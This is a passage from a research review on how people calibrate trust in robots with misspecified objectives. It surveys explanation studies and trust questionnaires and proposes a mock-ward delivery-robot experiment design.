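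| What the robot says | Patients are asleep by the long corridor | Robot is only saving time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "I have chosen the best route" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Its real reason | 6 | 2 | 4 |

If the hospital tested only the first situation, both explanations would look like successes. If it averaged the two situations, the empty one would look better. The benefit of the real reason appears only when the hospital compares the situations:

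calibration gain = (trust when sound − trust when wrong, with the explanation) − (the same difference without it)

This is 4 points for the real reason and 0 for the empty one.

None of the experiments with the river, the fire, the warehouse or the boxes allowed this comparison, because none included an explanation from a robot with the wrong objective. A test of calibration would need robots with right and wrong objectives that behave alike until they explain themselves. Participants would then decide, for example, whether to let the robot carry on, and would be penalised for wrongly trusting or doubting it. Some of the robots with wrong objectives should also give false reasons, since an honest admission is much easier to respond to correctly than a convincing excuse.

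Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, came close to such a test, but with faulty sensors instead of wrong objectives. They analysed data from 140 people, who searched buildings in an online game after a robot had judged each one safe or dangerous. One version of the robot was always right, while the other sometimes missed gunmen because its camera was faulty. The robot either gave only its verdict, added its confidence, or added what each of its sensors had detected. Players then chose whether to spend time putting on protective gear.

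| Added to the verdict | Trust in the good robot | Trust in the faulty robot | Correct decisions with the faulty robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.39 | 4.31 | 72% |
| Confidence | 6.18 | 6.15 | 92% |
| Sensor readings | 6.57 | 6.07 | 87% |

People made much better decisions with the faulty robot when it explained itself, and their missions succeeded far more often. But the explanations look harmful if judged by people's trust in the robot's ability. Without explanations, people trusted the good robot about 2 points more than the faulty one on a seven-point scale. When the robots stated their confidence, that difference almost disappeared.

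Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people decide when to believe the robot. For example, someone might have learned to put on protective gear whenever its confidence fell below 75 percent. A faulty robot that gives such warnings is more useful than one that doesn't, so it may deserve some of the extra trust. A calibration test should therefore measure overall trust and also check, decision by decision, whether people follow the robot when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

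Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and Jonker report that people's feelings of trust grew and recovered best when an artificial agent was honest about its abilities, but that a different kind of explanation led to appropriate trust more often.

### Can an explanation reveal the wrong objective?

Confidence and sensor readings tell people little about what a robot is trying to achieve. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested which explanations help people identify an agent's goal. The researchers trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with different rewards. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life as fast as possible. One hundred people saw explanations of an agent's behaviour and chose which of the four goals it had. Guessing would have been right 25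 percent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | How well people felt they understood, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps | 35% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 29% | 3.50 |
| Picture highlighting what influenced its next action | 23% | 3.23 |

Only with the video were people's answers clearly better than guessing across all four goals. People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but it hardly helped them. When they were very confident in an answer based on that description, they were right only 21 percent of the time.

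The study used game-playing programs and did not measure trust. But it suggests that a person could hear a robot announce each of its turns, feel well informed, and still not know its goal. Towers and colleagues also suspect that people were more willing to believe that an agent was trying to survive or eat dots than that it was trying to lose. If the same is true of robots, people may be slow to recognise a wrong objective that seems senseless to them.

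Satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence that it has worked. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) found that people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted it more. That could happen whether or not the robot deserved their trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. The paper advises making people actively check a recommendation, for example by asking them why it might be wrong.

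Specific explanations seem to work better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people and computers answering questions together, and found that explanations pointing to evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. For the delivery robot, "patients are asleep in rooms 4 to 9" would be a better explanation than "this route is less disruptive", because the nurse would know where to look.

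### Before, during or after?

Most of the evidence on timing favours explaining early. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, found that people trusted a robot more, and thought it more intelligent, when it predicted problems and explained them in advance than when it explained them afterwards. Zhu and Williams (2020) found that trust tended to be higher when a robot explained its actions before taking them. A driving study described in *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) compared explanations given seven seconds before a car acted, one second before and seven seconds after. People understood the car better when the explanation came earlier.

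Explaining during the event can work too. The robot by the river gave its reason as it turned, and the firefighting robot as it refused. Webb and colleagues describe a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it had tried to repair their trust after letting them down than if it had tried at the time. After an ordinary failure, though, a late admission can still help, as in the tangram experiment.

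These comparisons mostly concern trust or understanding, so they do not show which timing leads to the best calibration. Still, there is a good argument for explaining early. If the delivery robot says beforehand that it will take the short corridor to save time, a nurse can send it the other way, whereas after the trip the nurse can only decide whether to rely on the robot next time. An early explanation can also include a prediction, such as arriving two minutes sooner, which people can compare with what happens.

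Too many explanations can become a burden. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, ran a virtual search and rescue task in which a person secretly played a robot that sometimes departed from the plan. The robot explained every departure, explained only when asked, or never explained. Participants whose training encouraged them to ask communicated more than those who got explanations automatically, but their teams did no better. Teams performed best when the robot offered a moderate number of explanations without being asked.

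A robot could explain only the decisions that people would not expect and might want to stop. Kox and colleagues go further and suggest that it ask permission before departing from a plan, or that people agree in advance when it may do so. For instance, hospital staff could decide that the delivery robot may use the crowded corridor when patients are asleep beside the other one, but must ask before using it to save time.

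## How are perceived objectives, trust and engagement measured?

It is hard to tell from a low trust score what people think of a robot. Nurses might give a hospital's delivery robot a low score because they doubt its steering, suspect that it puts the pharmacy first, or understand its priorities and dislike them.

### Three questions about the objective

Questions about a robot's objective can concern three different things:

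- whether the person thinks the robot has understood its given objective
- whether the person knows what the robot is actually pursuing
- whether the person approves of what it is pursuing

Someone's belief about the robot's objective may not predict whether they think it understood its instruction or whether they approve of its behaviour. Suppose a robot told to disturb few people takes the crowded corridor to save time. One nurse thinks it understood the instruction but is ignoring it, and disapproves. Another thinks it never understood, but is pleased because the medicines arrive sooner. Both know it is trying to save time. If the robot instead takes the long corridor only because the floor is smoother, a third nurse may feel sure that it understood, approve of its consideration for others, and be wrong about its objective.

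Existing questionnaires contain items on perceived objectives, trust and engagement, though often under other names. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) adapts a questionnaire about trust in managers for use with robots. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) tested what people knew about a robot by asking them to predict its behaviour. The table pairs items from these studies with examples for the delivery robot.

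| Question | Published item | Illustration (not from a published scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Has it understood? | "The robot understands my goals in the mission" (*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*) | "The robot has understood that it should disturb few people" |
| What is it pursuing? | "What will the robot do after a 'closed door' alarm?" (Gebellí and colleagues) | "The short corridor is crowded and the long one is empty. Which will the robot take?" |
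| Do I approve? | "I like the robot's values" (*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*) | "The robot gives the right amount of weight to speed" |

In the original questionnaire, the item about understanding goals counts towards benevolence, and the one about values counts towards integrity. A nurse who recognises that a robot understands their goals will therefore raise its benevolence score, even if the robot works against those goals.

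Even a question about whether people noticed a change can be ambiguous. In the experiment with the dried-up river, Kox and colleagues (2024) asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how far the robot had acted in accordance with the plan. The average was 6.3 after the practice run and 3.8 after the mission in which the robot left the route. The researchers reasonably conclude that people noticed the change. But ratings of that mission varied widely, perhaps because "the plan" could mean either following the route or reaching the supplies on time. Someone who took it to mean reaching the supplies could fairly have answered that the robot kept to the plan.

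Open questions avoid some of these problems. After each military mission, Kox and colleagues asked students what they had learned about the basis and morality of their partner's decisions. Such questions can reveal objectives the researchers hadn't thought of, but someone has to interpret the answers.

### Asking whether the robot has learned

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, asked people directly whether a robot had learned their objective. Ten students used a joystick to show a robot arm how to do three tasks that the researchers had made too difficult to demonstrate properly. In one, the students had to carry a cup of coffee upright, but moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The robot had to infer the students' objective from these imperfect demonstrations.

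The students then saw what the robot had learned by each of three methods. One method assumed that they could have demonstrated any movement, so the robot copied their mistakes. Another compared their demonstrations with slightly altered versions of them. The researchers' method also compared the demonstrations with simpler movements that would have taken less effort to steer. If the simpler movements would have spilled more coffee, the robot could infer that the student was trying to keep the cup upright.

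A seven-point survey asked about five things:

- whether the robot had learned the student's objective
- how intuitive its behaviour was
- whether it had gone beyond the demonstrations to what the student meant
- how far the student would trust it if deployed
- whether the student would use the method again

The survey covered perceived objective understanding, trust and intention to continue. Students rated the researchers' method significantly higher than the other two methods (p < 0.01).

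Jonnavittula and Losey knew the true objective of each task, so they could also check these impressions. They calculated the robot's error, the distance between the true weights and the weights it had learned. They also calculated its regret, the reward it lost under the true objective by choosing its own movement instead of the best one. If the best movement earns 10 points and the robot's earns 7, its regret is 3. The method that students preferred also did best on both measures, so their impressions were broadly right.

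However, students could judge the robot only by its behaviour, which reveals regret more readily than error in its weights. A robot with the wrong weights may still choose the best movement in the situations people happen to see. Its regret in those situations is zero, so people will reasonably say that it has learned their objective and may give it a high score for understanding.

The ratings all favoured the same method, so the study also can't show whether students distinguished between a robot that had understood them and one they would trust. A robot that understood the objective but kept dropping the cup would test this better.

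### Feeling informed and being right

People's confidence that they understand a robot is different from what they know about it. Gebellí and colleagues tracked both for five weeks among 31 nurses and nursing assistants in a rehabilitation unit. A robot patrolled patients' rooms and sent an alert to the staff's phones if somebody was on the floor, a patient was standing alone, or a door that should have been open was closed. It entered 7,656 rooms and worked without the researchers present for most of that time.

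Staff completed 105 questionnaires in total, before and after a tutorial and then weekly. Because of shifts and holidays, only about 15 people took part in each round. The questionnaire had six multiple-choice questions about the robot, each with five options. For each question, people also rated how sure they were of their answer from 1 to 7 and said where their knowledge came from. The researchers converted both measures to a scale from 0 to 1.

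They also separated what staff had had a chance to learn from what they had not. The table shows averages for the 19 people who answered both before and after the tutorial.

| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| **Topics the tutorial covered** | | |
| Self-rated understanding | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Correct answers | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| **Topics it did not cover** | | |
| Self-rated understanding | 0.16 | 0.41 |
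| Correct answers | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The tutorial made people feel much better informed even about topics it had not mentioned, but their test scores on those topics did not rise significantly (p = 0.37). Random guessing would score 0.20, so they still knew little about those topics. Gebellí and colleagues advise comparing changes in confidence and test scores, not their levels, because a confidence of 0.5 does not mean the same as getting half the answers right.

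Later use of the robot had a similar effect. The more hours people spent logged in to its app, the more they felt they understood, both on topics they could have learned (r = 0.62) and on topics they could not (r = 0.30). *r* measures how closely two things go together, from −1 to 1. Test scores hardly improved with use on the learnable topics (r = 0.10) and fell on the others (r = −0.40). The researchers suggest that the robot worked in ways people did not expect, and that nothing in their experience corrected their guesses. Many people who were moderately sure of an answer said they had guessed it.

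These correlations are less certain than they look because many of the 67 questionnaires came from the same people but were treated as independent. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared people who had worked alongside the robot for up to a week with those who had done so for at least a month, but none of the differences was significant. Two of the six questions, as printed in the paper, are also almost identical.

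The questions were about what the robot did and how its sensors worked, not what it was trying to achieve. There is no obvious reason to expect people to judge their knowledge of objectives any better, and the people who watched Ms. Pacman agents also felt well informed by explanations that did not help them identify a goal. A questionnaire item such as "I understand what the robot is trying to do" is therefore a poor substitute for asking people to predict what the robot will do.

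Gebellí and colleagues expect trust to depend more on how well people think they understand a robot, and performance to depend more on how well they actually understand it, but they measured neither. If this is right, staff could come to trust a robot that has the wrong objective simply by getting used to it.

### What Cronbach's alpha shows

Most trust questionnaires ask several similar questions and average the answers, so that one badly understood question matters less. Researchers usually report how consistent the answers are as Cronbach's alpha:

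α = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the items ÷ variance of the total score)

Here *k* is the number of items, and variance measures how much people's answers differ. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total varies much more and alpha approaches 1. By a common rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.7 is acceptable.

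A questionnaire can have a high alpha even when it measures more than one thing. Suppose it has four questions about skill and four about goodwill, and the answers to each question have a variance of 1. Answers correlate at 0.8 within each group, but answers about skill are uncorrelated with answers about goodwill. The total score then has a variance of 27.2, and alpha is 8 ÷ 7 × (1 − 8 ÷ 27.2), or 0.81. A researcher might see that value and report a single trust score that combines two unrelated measures.

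Alpha also rises with the number of items. Forty items that correlate at only 0.1 on average have an alpha of 0.82. Alpha does not measure validity, which is whether the questions measure what the researcher thinks they measure. Questions about how much people like a robot's colour could have an excellent alpha without measuring trust.

### Three trust questionnaires

Three questionnaires illustrate the choices that researchers face. Although their names refer to trust, they mostly measure perceived trustworthiness.

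| | Trusting Beliefs scale | Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | Trust Perception Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 11 | 20 (10 in a short form) | 40 (14 in a short form) |
| Dimensions | Ability, benevolence, integrity | Reliable, competent, ethical, transparent, benevolent | One overall score |
| Answers | Agreement, from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 | How well each word fits, or "Does Not Fit" | Percentage of the time, from 0 to 100 |
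| Can it register doubt about the objective? | Yes, mainly through benevolence | Partly, through the three moral dimensions | Mainly as a failure to follow instructions |

**The Trusting Beliefs scale** began as a questionnaire about a legal-advice website. Kox and colleagues adapted it for the military missions and the river experiment. It has four items on ability, three on benevolence and four on integrity, such as "I believe that my partner would act in my best interest". On the military missions, alpha averaged 0.88 for ability, 0.80 for benevolence and 0.86 for integrity. In both experiments, benevolence and ability sometimes changed differently, which is better evidence than alpha that the scale is valid for robots. The scale seems able to distinguish doubt about whose interests the robot serves from doubt about its skill, but none of its items measure what people think the robot is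 pursuing.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust asks people to rate single words or short phrases. Its developers, Malle and Ullman, describe it in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023). They had 92 people sort 41 terms into groups of their own choosing and found five clusters, two about performance (reliable and competent) and three about morality (ethical, transparent and benevolent).

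People seem to distinguish these dimensions more sharply in theory than when they rate a particular robot. Items within a dimension are consistent with one another, with alphas from the 0.70s to the 0.90s, but scores on different dimensions often correlate above 0.50. In statistical analyses, the dimensions usually fall into only two groups, performance and morality. However, Malle and Ullman report that when people learned something about an agent's kindness, their benevolence ratings changed more than their other ratings.

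*Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the benevolence words as "benevolent", "kind", "considerate" and "has goodwill". None of these words indicates whom the robot is benevolent towards. A delivery robot that wakes nobody but keeps making the nurse step aside is considerate to patients and inconsiderate to staff, so two nurses with the same view of it could give it different scores, depending on whom they had in mind.

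The "Does Not Fit" option lets people skip words that seem absurd for a robot, but anyone who uses it drops out of that average, as many of the people watching Nao's favouritism did. *Mortal vs. Machine* leaves out benevolence, partly because existing items about it have high dropout, and instead measures ability and "value congruence", which is how well the robot's priorities in a trade-off match the person's own. This is close to measuring whether the person approves of the robot's objective.

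On the **Trust Perception Scale**, people rate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, "function successfully" or "tell the truth". The short form includes "follow directions" and "perform exactly as instructed". Ratings on these two items should drop if a robot does the wrong task, but they wouldn't show whether it misheard its instructions or had an objective of its own.

Percentages also describe random faults better than mistaken objectives. A nurse might think that a robot follows directions 90 percent of the time if it goes wrong at random on one trip in ten, or if it goes wrong on every trip at visiting time and those make up a tenth of its trips.

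The evidence for the last two questionnaires has gaps. Korpan's *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) points out that the Trust Perception Scale's validation studies used undergraduates and a simulated soldier's robot, while people in the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust's studies read sentences about a robot instead of meeting one. The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue, also checks how fully the published papers document each questionnaire. The Trust Perception Scale meets 31 percent of the database's criteria, and only 11 of the 14 short-form items could be found in the paper (*Trust Perception Scale-HRI*, 2024). The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust meets 23 percent (*Multidimensional Measure of Trust*, 2024), partly because much of the information is in Ullman's dissertation.

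The choice of questionnaire can change the size of a result. The pilot study in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) used 12 adapted items from the Trust Perception Scale and nine from a scale that put more weight on feelings, such as whether the robot seemed to care about helping. Both sets of items were highly consistent (alphas of 0.89 and 0.95). Among the 24 people whose robot could understand them well enough, a robot that offered encouragement and help scored higher than a neutral one by 18 points out of 100 on the first scale and 28 on the second. Part of this difference may come from the format, because people answered the first scale with an awkward touchpad slider.

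Malle and Ullman suggest that a single question, "Do you trust X to do Y?", can work when researchers can say exactly what Y is. For example, a hospital could ask staff whether they trust the robot to bring the right medicine and, separately, whether they trust it to choose the corridor.

### How a total score can hide a fall in benevolence

Suppose a nurse rates the delivery robot on the Trusting Beliefs scale, using a seven-point format, before and after learning that it took the crowded corridor because the pharmacy was waiting. Afterwards, the nurse is more confident that the robot can find its way and gives it some credit for admitting its reason, but no longer thinks it puts the ward first.

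| | Number of items | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 4 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Integrity | 4 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| All items | 11 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The final total is (4 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 5.5) ÷ 11, which is 5. Someone who reported only this total would conclude that learning the robot's priorities had no effect. Even if the other two scores had stayed the same, a two-point fall in benevolence would have lowered the total by only 0.55, because three of the 11 items measure it. In the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, where four of the 20 items measure benevolence, the same fall would lower the total by 0.4.

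In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a small humanoid robot violated the trust of 14 people. Their moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003), but their performance trust did not (p = 0.07). The sample is too small to show that performance trust was unaffected, but a single combined trust score would have hidden the difference.

### Measuring what people do

Behaviour, such as the bets in the wrong-task study, shows whether people will actually depend on a robot, but each kind of behaviour has other possible explanations.

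| Measure | What researchers record | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | How often people follow the robot's advice | They would have made the same choice anyway |
| Takeover | How often and how early people take control | They expect a lot of the robot and react to the first sign of trouble |
| Checking | How often people inspect its work or look up from their own | Checking is easy, or the robot is new and interesting |
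| Delegation | Whether people hand over a task they could do themselves | They are busy, or want to be kind to their partner |

Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024), in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, describe earlier work on a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which people's use of automation after a fault depended on both their trust in it and their confidence in their own ability. An experienced nurse and a new one could therefore trust the delivery robot equally but differ in how readily they overrule it.

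Comparing how often people use a robot in different situations can reveal more about the objective they suspect it has. A nurse who sends the robot on 90 percent of night-time deliveries but 40 percent of those during visiting hours probably has a specific worry, unlike one who sends it on 65 percent of both. That worry might be about how well the robot steers among people rather than about its objective, so the researchers would have to ask the nurse.

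Small movements can also indicate how people feel about a robot. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, tracked people while a robot arm helped them pour chemicals. They recorded how much each person faced the end of the arm, how far their head moved, how quickly they reacted and how closely their hand matched the arm's speed. Participants also said which of two arm movements made them trust the robot more. A computer model predicted these preferences with 84 percent accuracy.

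The model also used features of the robot's movement, such as its smoothness, so not all of that accuracy came from people's behaviour. The behavioural signals are also ambiguous. Campagna and colleagues cite some research in which uneasy people moved more and other research in which they froze. Someone who prefers one of the robot's movements to another may still trust it little in both cases, or fully in both.

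### Ratings during the task

A questionnaire given only at the end of a task cannot show when trust changed. Kox and colleagues (2024) therefore paused the river task at fixed points to ask about trust, and assured people that the time spent answering did not count. This let them see that trust in the silent robot fell before anyone knew the result. Repeating a long questionnaire encourages people to answer without thinking, which is one reason Malle and Ullman recommend their ten-item version for repeated measurement.

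Dekarske and colleagues let 65 students report their trust in a robot at any time by moving a slider. The students told a simulated robot arm on a space station where to put coloured blocks. One version of the robot always put the block in the right place, and the other got it wrong half of the time. When students moved the slider, they lowered it by an average of 15 points out of 100 with the unreliable version and raised it by an average of 16 with the reliable one.

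Participants gave trust ratings for only 556 of the 2,061 blocks they saw the robot handle, mostly for the last block in each set of four. When someone didn't touch the slider, their trust may have stayed the same, or they may have been too busy to use it.

The slider also recorded no reasons. In 85 percent of answers to a later survey, students said that accuracy or the placing of the blocks had changed their trust, and in two they said that the robot was not listening to their commands. Those two answers may reflect a suspicion of something other than clumsiness, but a 15-point fall on the slider would not show the difference. Dekarske and colleagues recommend a questionnaire with several dimensions for studying matters such as the developers' intentions. A slider could still show when a nurse's trust drops, and the researcher could then ask what the nurse thinks the robot is trying to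 do. However, the question itself might lead the nurse to suspect that the robot has a hidden aim.

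## How should an experiment on this question be designed?

An experiment has to change the objective a robot seems to have without changing anything else that might lower trust. This is difficult with the delivery robot, because taking the crowded corridor also puts it in people's way. If people trusted it less than a robot that took the long corridor, that might only be because they were annoyed at having to move.

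One solution is to keep the robot's route the same and change the surroundings. Suppose the robot always takes a short corridor where people have to step aside for it. When patients are asleep beside the long corridor, this route is what we would expect from a robot that is trying to disturb few people. When the long corridor is empty, the same route suggests that the robot is trying to save time. The harm to the people who step aside is equal in both cases, as it was in the search game with red circles and pink triangles.

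### A mock ward with two corridors

Suppose researchers lay out part of a university building as a ward. Each participant works at a trolley in the short corridor, sorting dummy medicines for a small payment per item, and can see the junction where the robot chooses its route. The researchers explain that the robot's objective is to deliver medicines while disturbing as few people as possible, counting patients and staff equally, and then give participants a short quiz on this. Before each delivery, participants copy the number of people in each corridor from a screen, so they know which route would disturb fewer people.

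For half of the participants, the robot's behaviour always matches its given objective. For the other half, it stops matching after four trips. Within each half, some participants see legible motion and some see ordinary motion, which makes four groups.

| Trips | Short corridor | Long corridor | Robot's route | Questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Participant and parked beds | Empty | Long | Full trust questionnaire after trip 4 |
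| 5 and 6 | Participant only | Four patients asleep (matching groups) or empty (mismatched groups) | Short | One trust question after trip 5, full questionnaire after trip 6 |
| 7 | Participant and parked beds | Empty | Long | One trust question |

The first four trips set people's expectations. The parked beds slow the robot down, so the long corridor is both the faster route and the less disruptive one. The two objectives lead to different routes only once the beds are gone, much as moving the coin separated "go right" from "get the coin".

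The robot takes the short corridor twice so that people are less likely to dismiss the choice as an accident. Trip 7 helps them rule out a stuck route planner and shows whether trust recovers when the behaviour returns to normal. Trust may not recover. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes people judging software agents that intervened to a suitable degree, then an unsuitable one, then a suitable one again. Average trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, although people rated the last intervention as appropriate.

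The robot must also seem equally skilled in every group. In an experiment described in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), robots had either a correct or an incorrect model of their human partner's attitude to risk. The incorrect model made the team perform worse, so poor results alone could have damaged trust. In the mock ward, the robot always delivers the right medicines undamaged and covers the same route in the same time, whether or not its behaviour suggests a different objective.

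Legible motion needs more care because it can lengthen the robot's path. The legible robot starts curving towards its chosen corridor 5 metres before the junction, while the ordinary one drives straight and then turns. If the curve makes this stretch 3 percent longer, it adds 15 centimetres, or 0.3 seconds at half a metre per second. To offset this delay, the researchers can start the legible robot 0.3 seconds earlier. They can also set the same limits on acceleration and turning speed for both robots.

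The researchers should then check that ratings of ability are similar. Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2021) achieved something similar in *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, a study with 24 people and a small rolling robot. The robot's two kinds of behaviour seemed about equally competent, but people rated one as warmer. A non-significant difference would not show that skill was equal, so the researchers should decide beforehand the largest difference they would accept and test whether the actual difference is smaller.

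### A choice that costs something

After trip 7, participants choose either the robot or a human porter to make two more deliveries, one with beds in the short corridor and one without. The screen shows that the long corridor will be empty both times. The robot costs nothing to use, while the porter costs $1 from the participant's earnings and never gets in the way. Moving the trolley for the robot costs about $1.50 in lost work.

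When the beds are gone, participants save money by hiring the porter if they think the robot is more than two-thirds likely to come through their corridor. When the beds are there, a robot with either objective should take the long corridor, so someone who still pays for the porter probably objects to the robot itself or thinks it is faulty.

Asking about each situation separately follows *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), where people chose which of two Pacman agents should play for them to achieve a particular goal. An agent could suit one goal but not another. There is also some evidence that choices like these reflect trust. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), people were more likely to let a delivery robot work autonomously when their trust in it was high.

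### What did participants think had happened?

Some participants will miss the mismatch, and others will take it for a fault. The manipulation check should distinguish these groups, but it could also put ideas into people's heads, so it comes after the choice:

- Which corridor did the robot take on trips 5 and 6, and which would have disturbed fewer people?
- Why do you think it took that route?
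- Was the robot working properly? (yes, no or can't tell)
- If both corridors were clear and only you were in the short one, which would it take?

The "can't tell" option matters because people who have to choose will guess. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a study in which participants could choose this option when judging which of two game-playing programs had a malfunction. The open question matters too, because people can share the same wrong idea. When Towers and colleagues showed people pictures highlighting what had influenced a Ms. Pacman agent, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

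Excluding people who missed the mismatch would bias the comparison. Those who notice it may be more attentive or more suspicious than those who don't, and the researchers couldn't select similar people from the matching groups, which have no mismatch to notice. The researchers should test the set-up on a few people at a time, adjusting it until at least nine in ten notice the mismatch, and then analyse everyone in the experiment. This includes people who notice the mismatch but suspect a fault, since the experiment is partly meant to measure how often that happens.

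Participants may also guess the purpose and answer accordingly. The researchers can truthfully say that they are studying how people work alongside a delivery robot, without mentioning trust or mismatches. At the end, before explaining the purpose, they ask each participant what they thought the study was about. They then check whether the results change when those who guessed are excluded.

In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), forty people built three block figures by following instructions from a robot or a human partner, who gave a wrong instruction in the second round. Guo considered asking participants directly how the mistake had changed their trust, but left the question out because it might have revealed that the mistake was deliberate.

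Repeated trust questionnaires can also reveal the study's purpose, so the mock-ward experiment uses a single trust question after trips 5 and 7, mixed with questions about noise and workload. A randomly chosen quarter of participants could also skip every trust question before the end of trip 6. If their scores then differ from everyone else's, the earlier questions probably affected trust.

### Order and the passage of time

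Each participant sees only one of the four versions of the robot. Showing each person several versions would require fewer participants, but someone who had noticed one robot taking the wrong corridor would probably be suspicious of the next.

Researchers often vary the order of conditions to deal with order effects. Bhat and colleagues, for example, used a Latin square, in which each of their three robots came first, second and third equally often. This balances the effects of practice, but people still remember the robots they have already seen. Order can matter more than the thing under study. Flook and colleagues found that how close people would let a robot come depended significantly on whether the person or the robot had approached first (p = 0.006), but not on which type of error the robot had made.

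Trust can also change because people get used to a robot. In Guo's experiment, ratings of the robot's competence fell from 6.19 to 4.39 after its mistake, but ratings of its benevolence rose from 3.36 to 4.54. The robot had just admitted the mistake was its own, which may have made it seem kinder, or people may have warmed to it with time. Every robot made the mistake, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. In the mock ward, the matching groups spend as long with the robot as the mismatched groups do, so the researchers can subtract the matching groups' change in trust from that of the mismatched groups.

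### Would a video do?

Videos are cheaper than a real robot and make it easy to show every participant the same behaviour. They reproduce some results found with real robots but not others.

In *Vid2Real HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) compared online videos with in-person encounters. They showed four first-person videos of a four-legged robot that needed somebody to open a door to 385 people online. They then repeated two of the conditions in person with 26 people at the same door, while a hidden operator steered the robot.

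| | Robot waited silently | Robot looked at the person and asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence, online (out of 5) | 3.15 | 3.83 |
| Social intelligence, in person (out of 5) | 3.43 | 3.95 |
| Willingness to help, online (out of 5) | 3.37 | 4.38 |
| Opened the door in person | 1 of 13 | 11 of 13 |

The effect was in the same direction in both settings. But people online leaned towards saying they would help even the silent robot, while almost nobody at the real door helped it. Offering money with a cookie also reduced acceptance in both settings, but by more in person.

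Other comparisons disagree. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a virtual robot and a physical one influenced people's decisions equally. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) cites work by Woods and colleagues that found strong general agreement between reactions to a robot approaching in person and on video. But *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* reports a review of 12 studies in which 79 percent of 39 effects favoured a robot in the room and 10 percent favoured one on a screen.

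Physical presence can lower trust too. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) compares online and physical versions of a wiring task. Ratings of trust and competence were 5.74 online and 4.87 in person (p = 0.037), although people found the help about equally useful. A companion paper, *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI* (2026), suggests that real wires made a mistake seem more dangerous.

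People can also report similar trust but behave differently. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) had 28 people guard computer servers with the help of patrol robots, either in real buildings or in a virtual copy. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.66), though with 14 people in each, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference. People in the real buildings mostly stayed by the monitors and described the robots as tools, such as "glorified security cameras". Those in the virtual copy patrolled more and tended to describe the robots as assistants.

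Videos are good for testing whether people notice the mismatch and for estimating the direction of an effect. Studying the choice between the robot and the porter requires a real corridor, where people have to move.

### Scripted, operated or learned

Many experiments use a hidden operator or a fixed script, which keeps the robot's behaviour consistent. Heron and Lau object that this removes the delays and misunderstandings that people will experience with real robots. In their study, the robot worked autonomously and the researcher left the room. But autonomy can introduce accidental failures, which would make the robot's skill vary between groups.

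As a compromise, the robot in the mock ward could drive itself and choose its own corridor by calculating the best route for its objective. It would use the same navigation software in every group, but minimise the number of people disturbed in the matching groups and minimise time in the mismatched groups. A researcher would watch with an emergency stop, record every intervention, and exclude trips that go wrong using a rule decided in advance.

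Researchers have used wrong objectives like this before. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), they gave a robot arm carrying a cup an objective with one or all of its weights wrong. The robot really was optimising that objective, and people corrected the arm by hand.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to the case of a robot that has learned a wrong objective. In its example, a woman pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot can represent its distance from the table but not from people. Her push also brings the arm nearer the table, so the robot learns to stay near the table.

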